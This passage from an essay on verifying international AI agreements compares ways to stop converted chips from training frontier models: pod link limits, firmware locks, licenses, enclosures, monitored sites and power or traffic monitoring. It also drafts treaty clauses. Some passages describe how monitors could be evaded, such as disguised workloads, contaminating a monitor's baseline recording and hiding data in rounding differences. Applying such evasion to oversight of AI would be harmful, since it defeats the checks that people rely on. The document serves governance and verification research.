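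In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart turn this difference into a conversion. A data center would divide its chips into "pods" of perhaps 128. Chips inside a pod could exchange data at full speed, but the pod's link to the outside would be extremely slow. They work out a possible limit using Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights that Meta released in 2024:

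1. At two bytes per weight, one set of gradients takes up about 810 gigabytes. A pod training in the usual way would send and receive that much every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second in each direction.
2. A pod running the model reads at most about 40,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At 17 bits each, that comes to 85 kilobytes a second.
3. Newer training methods let pods exchange gradients about 100 times less often and compress them about 100 times. Together, these could cut the traffic for training to 13.1 megabytes a second.
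4. A limit of 125 kilobytes a second, or 1 megabit, would leave enough room for inference but slow even the newer methods about a hundredfold.

Scher and Thiergart offer these numbers as an illustration. Loading the model onto a pod at that speed would take 75 days, so they suggest a switch that opens a fast connection about every 48 hours. The limit might also rule out generating images and video, which contain far more data than text.

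*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) raises the objection that researchers at Google DeepMind have trained models with about 100 times less bandwidth than before. That result doesn't defeat the proposed limit, which already allows for a 10,000-fold reduction, but further progress could.

A more immediate problem is that a single pod could reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP without any outside link. At the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, a pod of 128 H100s would take three months, and a pod of chips five times as fast would take less than three weeks. Link limits are therefore better suited to a cap on much larger training runs.

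Inspectors would examine the cables and switches during random visits and watch them by camera between visits. They would also have to look for hidden radio equipment, since a connection as fast as a 5G phone's might be enough for a pod to join a training run. One precaution is to put each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

Scher and Thiergart think this could be ready in less than two years, mostly with existing technology. But they acknowledge that a government could easily undo it by changing the network equipment, which might take days or weeks and require only ordinary parts that any data center operator can buy. Like a sealed Trident tube, a chip in a pod is intact and lacks only something its owner can easily replace.

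Manufacturers could make the limit more durable by building it into new chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes two versions, a fixed pod and an adjustable cap on how many chips can connect. The fixed pod would be harder to undo, but nobody could change its size if training methods changed.

### Locks in firmware and licenses

Firmware is the low-level software that controls a chip's basic functions. For example, a manufacturer could release a version that blocks training across more than 16 chips. Inspectors would have each chip report its firmware version through attestation and check that nobody had reinstalled an older one.

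Scher and Thiergart estimate that such locks would take two to five years to develop, and warn that it would be hard to make them withstand a determined state. Blocking backpropagation, the calculation that produces the gradients, would be even harder. They think it may be impossible, because backpropagation so closely resembles the other mathematics a chip performs. Owners of chips already in use could also decline to install the update.

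Nvidia tried something similar in 2021, when it began selling graphics cards that mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum at about half speed, hoping to leave more cards for video gamers. The restriction failed on the first model within weeks, partly through Nvidia's own mistake, and by mid-2022 miners could get full speed from later models too. The miners were private individuals and companies trying to save money. A government trying to train a powerful AI model would have more resources and a stronger motive.

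A software lock is also easier to reverse at scale than a physical conversion. Air Force mechanics would have to restore B-52Hs one at a time, but once someone has found a way around a firmware lock, the owner can apply it to every chip of the same model with almost no extra work.

Expiring licenses would reduce this risk. A chip would work for a set period or number of operations and then need a new license, signed by the agreement's technical body. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design in which 10,000 small security circuits spread across the chip each check the license. Together, the circuits would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. Leading chip companies would need an estimated 18 months to four years to develop these controls, and enough of the new chips would be in use after another four years.

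An ordinary lock requires the owner to do something to regain the forbidden use, while a licensed chip stops working unless the other side keeps approving it. A license is therefore much harder to reverse, as long as the owner can't forge one, but it also gives the other side power over hospitals, banks and other services that rely on the chips. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) criticizes full shutdown as too drastic and proposes a control that slows a chip by degrees.

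### Enclosures that show or punish tampering

The security of a lock on a chip depends on how well it is protected from tampering. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each chip in an enclosure with a second, simpler processor that can monitor everything going in and out and could enforce rules about what the chip does. If someone opened the enclosure, a detection system would erase the chip's secret keys and could also blow tiny fuses to disable the chip permanently.

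A less ambitious option is a tamper-evident enclosure, which only has to show that someone has opened it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) recommends this type where inspectors can visit and misuse does not have to be stopped at once. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also favors tamper evidence for treaties, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 23,000 seals in place at nuclear facilities. Someone with the right tools can break a seal but can't easily hide the break.

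Scher and Thiergart think engineers could fit secure enclosures to existing chips or servers in one to three years. The engineers would have to cool a very hot chip without leaving openings in the enclosure, and both governments would have to trust the second processor.

An owner could reverse the conversion at almost no cost by breaking a seal, though the next inspection would reveal it. Opening a self-disabling enclosure would destroy the chip, so the owner would have to buy another. Of the methods that could be applied to existing chips, the enclosure comes closest to the B-1B conversion, in which crews destroyed the parts needed for the nuclear role.

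### Monitored sites

Moving chips to a declared facility does not alter them, but it makes every other restriction easier to check. The MIRI draft would require that inspectors be able to reach each cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. Owners of smaller clusters could send their chips to a large data center and keep using them over the internet, as cloud customers already do.

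Inspectors would count the chips and watch the doors. The INF Treaty offers a model. It stationed inspectors permanently outside certain missile factories, where they could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. All of this is possible now. A country could reverse the arrangement simply by trucking the chips away or expelling the inspectors, but either would be obvious within hours.

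### Watching what the chips do

Inspectors could also leave the chips unrestricted and monitor what they are used for. The simplest approach is to measure a chip's electricity use and have a program classify the work as training or inference. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tested this with a current probe on a single chip, using 1,610 recordings, 680 of them from workloads designed to mislead. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used readings from the chips' own sensors and included 59 disguised training workloads.

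*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that classifiers of this kind have reached 97 or 98 percent accuracy, but detected some unfamiliar disguises less than half the time. Kimpson tested an alternative that Scher and Thiergart had suggested, in which inspectors first record the chip doing its declared work, then treat any departure from that recording as suspicious. New START's exhibition records served a similar purpose.

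On one Nvidia H200, Kimpson's monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. These results are impressive, but the model was tiny by current standards and no operator was adapting its tactics to evade the monitor.

The weak point was the first recording. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore need to know exactly what a chip was doing during that first recording, which might mean reading sensitive code.

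A meter for a whole building would be less intrusive. Chips training together alternate between calculating and exchanging gradients about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls rhythmically. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that a tracking program could detect at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of simulated power readings, but other repetitive work could cause false detections. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) treats it as an open question how tightly such sensors can limit hidden computation.

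Network traffic provides another check. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose taps on every cable entering or leaving a data center. The taps would record a short digital fingerprint of all the data, so that the owner could not later change its account of what had passed through. An auditor could then demand some of the original data and test it at a secure facility. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

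The auditor could re-run a sample of the declared work at that facility. Chips often round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, and an owner could hide information in those differences. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes a way to reproduce inference exactly, so that any mismatch counts as a failure. Scher and Thiergart expect the re-running method to take one to five years to develop, partly because both governments would have to trust the facility with their secrets.

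Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around monitoring on or beside the chip until this research is much further along. Monitoring also doesn't make repurposing any harder to reverse. The owner can start training at any moment, so the value of monitoring depends entirely on how soon someone notices.

### How the methods compare

The readiness figures below come mainly from Scher and Thiergart. The reversal costs are estimates based on the work involved, because nobody has published prices.

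| Method | What inspectors check | Readiness | Likely reversal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow links between pods | Cables, switches, hidden radios | Under two years | New network equipment, fitted in days or weeks |
| Firmware lock | Firmware version | Two to five years | Close to zero per chip once someone finds a way around it |
| Expiring license | License records and chip security | Two to five years, then wider deployment | High, unless the owner can forge licenses |
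| Tamper-evident enclosure | Seals and casing | One to three years | Low, but leaves marks |
| Self-disabling enclosure | Seals and casing | One to three years | A new chip |
| Monitored site | Chip count, doors, vehicles | Available now | Transport, or expelling inspectors |
| Workload monitoring | Power, traffic, repeated work | Early tests; one to five years for re-running | None |
| Chip built only for inference | Chip design and random samples | At least two years, plus production time | A new chip |

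The last row describes replacing chips rather than converting them. Companies already sell chips specialized for inference, but owners could easily adapt some of them for training. To be useful here, an inference chip would have to be deliberately designed to be bad at training, much as a submarine tube is useless for a Trident missile once a navy has made it too narrow.

### Where running a model becomes part of training it

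All these methods depend on training and inference being different activities, but reinforcement learning combines them. The model attempts many problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can take up much of the computation.

Slow links would do little to stop this. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, a pod of 128 H100s could generate about 8,000 tokens a second, or nearly 700 million a day, while using only 17 of its permitted 125 kilobytes a second. It could send those attempts to another pod that adjusts the weights, then load the new weights when the fast connection next opened. Scher and Thiergart warn that link limits could lose much of their effect if developers used most of their computation to generate training data.

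Power monitoring has the same problem. A chip does the same calculation whether it is answering a customer's question or producing an answer for training, so its electricity use may look identical. Inspectors would have to find out whether the answers went to customers or into training.

Inspectors could partly address this problem by registering a digital fingerprint of each approved model and comparing it with the weights on the converted chips, since a chip that only runs an existing model never needs new weights. This check would detect ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the model producing the attempts keeps changing, but it would miss an owner that used an unchanged model to write training material for a different one.

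Spreading the work over many sites, none of which looks like a large project, makes the line even harder to enforce. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning is well suited to being spread out this way because the sites need to exchange fewer updates.

Inference can also make a model more capable without further training, for example when the model tries a problem many times or reasons for longer. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that this sometimes uses as much computation as a small training run, yet current rules apply to training. A cap could cover both training and inference, but then a chip repurposed for inference would still count toward it.

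Scher and colleagues accepted unrestricted inference partly because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that running existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence. Models now do a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, which weakens that assumption.

### Six draft clauses

The MIRI draft contains parts of a conversion rule, and New START's history suggests how to fill the gaps.

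1. **Forbidden capability.** *A converted chip shall not contribute to training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, either by adjusting its weights or by generating data for its training.* The threshold comes from the MIRI draft. The reference to generated data is an inference from the problem of reinforcement learning. New START's phrase "incapable of employing" left too much open, so this clause names the activity.

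2. **Accepted procedures.** *An annex shall list the permitted procedures for each model of chip, including every part to be removed, altered or sealed. Owners may not substitute their own.* The MIRI draft lists possible restrictions on links, speed and numerical precision, and lets the technical body update its verification methods. The detailed list of parts and the ban on substitutes are inferences from the treaty record, since New START neither defined "critical components" nor stopped owners from inventing procedures.

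3. **Reversibility.** *Conversion need not be permanent. Each procedure shall have a tested reversal time, and any chip that its owner could restore faster than an agreed minimum shall remain in the count.* This is an inference from the dispute over the American conversions. The test should assume that the owner has spare parts and trained staff.

4. **Contesting a method.** *The owner shall demonstrate a new procedure before using it. The other side shall have 60 days to object, and the chips shall count as unconverted until the parties resolve the objection.* The MIRI draft gives the United States and China a veto over the technical body's decisions. The demonstration, the deadline and the rule about counting are inferences from New START, under which the owner did not need the other side's consent.

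5. **Repeat checks.** *Inspectors may examine any converted chip at any site, including sites that also hold unconverted chips. If inspections stop for more than 30 days, the owner shall switch the converted chips off.* The MIRI draft provides for continuous verification and requires owners to power off chips whose use the technical body cannot adequately verify. The mention of mixed sites and the 30-day limit are inferences, drawn from the gap in New START's rules for bomber bases and from the inspections that stopped in 2020 and never resumed.

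6. **End of the agreement.** *A state that withdraws shall give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, surrender its large clusters or make them permanently inoperable. If the agreement expires, conversions and inspections shall continue for another 12 months.* The withdrawal rule comes from the MIRI draft. The rule on expiry is an inference from what happened in February 2026, when the United States became free to reverse its conversions overnight. The MIRI draft has no expiry date and so does not need one.

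The third clause would keep most converted chips in the count, because owners could reverse almost every conversion method available today within weeks. Owners would still need a reason to convert, so the agreement could set a separate, higher ceiling for converted chips, much as START I had a separate limit for non-nuclear bombers.

The fourth clause also has a drawback, because a government could object to every procedure to keep its rival's chips idle. The parties could reduce that risk by agreeing on several procedures before the cap took effect and by requiring an objector to identify a specific way to reverse the procedure. The MIRI draft sets a much shorter timetable for disputes than the nuclear treaties do, giving a country 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to answer it.

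The withdrawal rule is the least likely to work as written. A government that has decided to leave may have little interest in giving up its most valuable computers before it goes, and Scher and colleagues cite North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a warning. They mention stronger options, such as chips that need approval from several countries to keep running. Those would make the rule enforceable, but each country would have to give its rivals the power to switch off part of its economy.

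### Is a lock ever as good as removal?

A skeptic could accept all six clauses and still argue that a locked chip is only being held in reserve. Its circuits are intact, its owner knows how to use it, and the lock lasts only until the owner tries to break it and succeeds. Russia made this argument about the American submarine tubes. It is stronger for chips, because a government might take several years to restore a bomber fleet but could unlock 100,000 chips in one night.

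Supporters of conversion can reply that a lock does not have to last forever if the other side discovers a breach in time to respond. The warning time is roughly:

Warning = time to reverse the conversion + time to train the model − time to detect the breach

This assumes that detection starts when the owner begins the reversal. The amount of warning depends heavily on the size of the forbidden run. The table below is based on the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume and on the owner being able to link the chips well.

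| H100s restored | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3 months | 250 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | About 3 years |
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | About 4 months |

Kimpson and colleagues simulated how quickly a power meter would detect disguised training runs. The operator's best disguise nearly doubled the computation needed to train a model, but the meter still detected 44 percent of such runs within an hour, 75 percent within six hours and 87 percent within a day. A day's delay would hardly matter for a four-month run on 100,000 chips, but a three-hour run would often finish before it was detected.

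So the reply is convincing for very large training runs but weak for runs near the MIRI draft's threshold. Scher and colleagues deliberately set that threshold below the level at which they expected models to be dangerous, so a single breach might not be a disaster. Their plan relies on other countries being willing to act on the warning, first with sanctions and, as a last resort, with military force.

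Detection also requires inspectors, and a chip agreement could lose them as easily as New START did. A government that doubts the agreement will last therefore has good reason to demand that its rival destroy some chips rather than convert them all.
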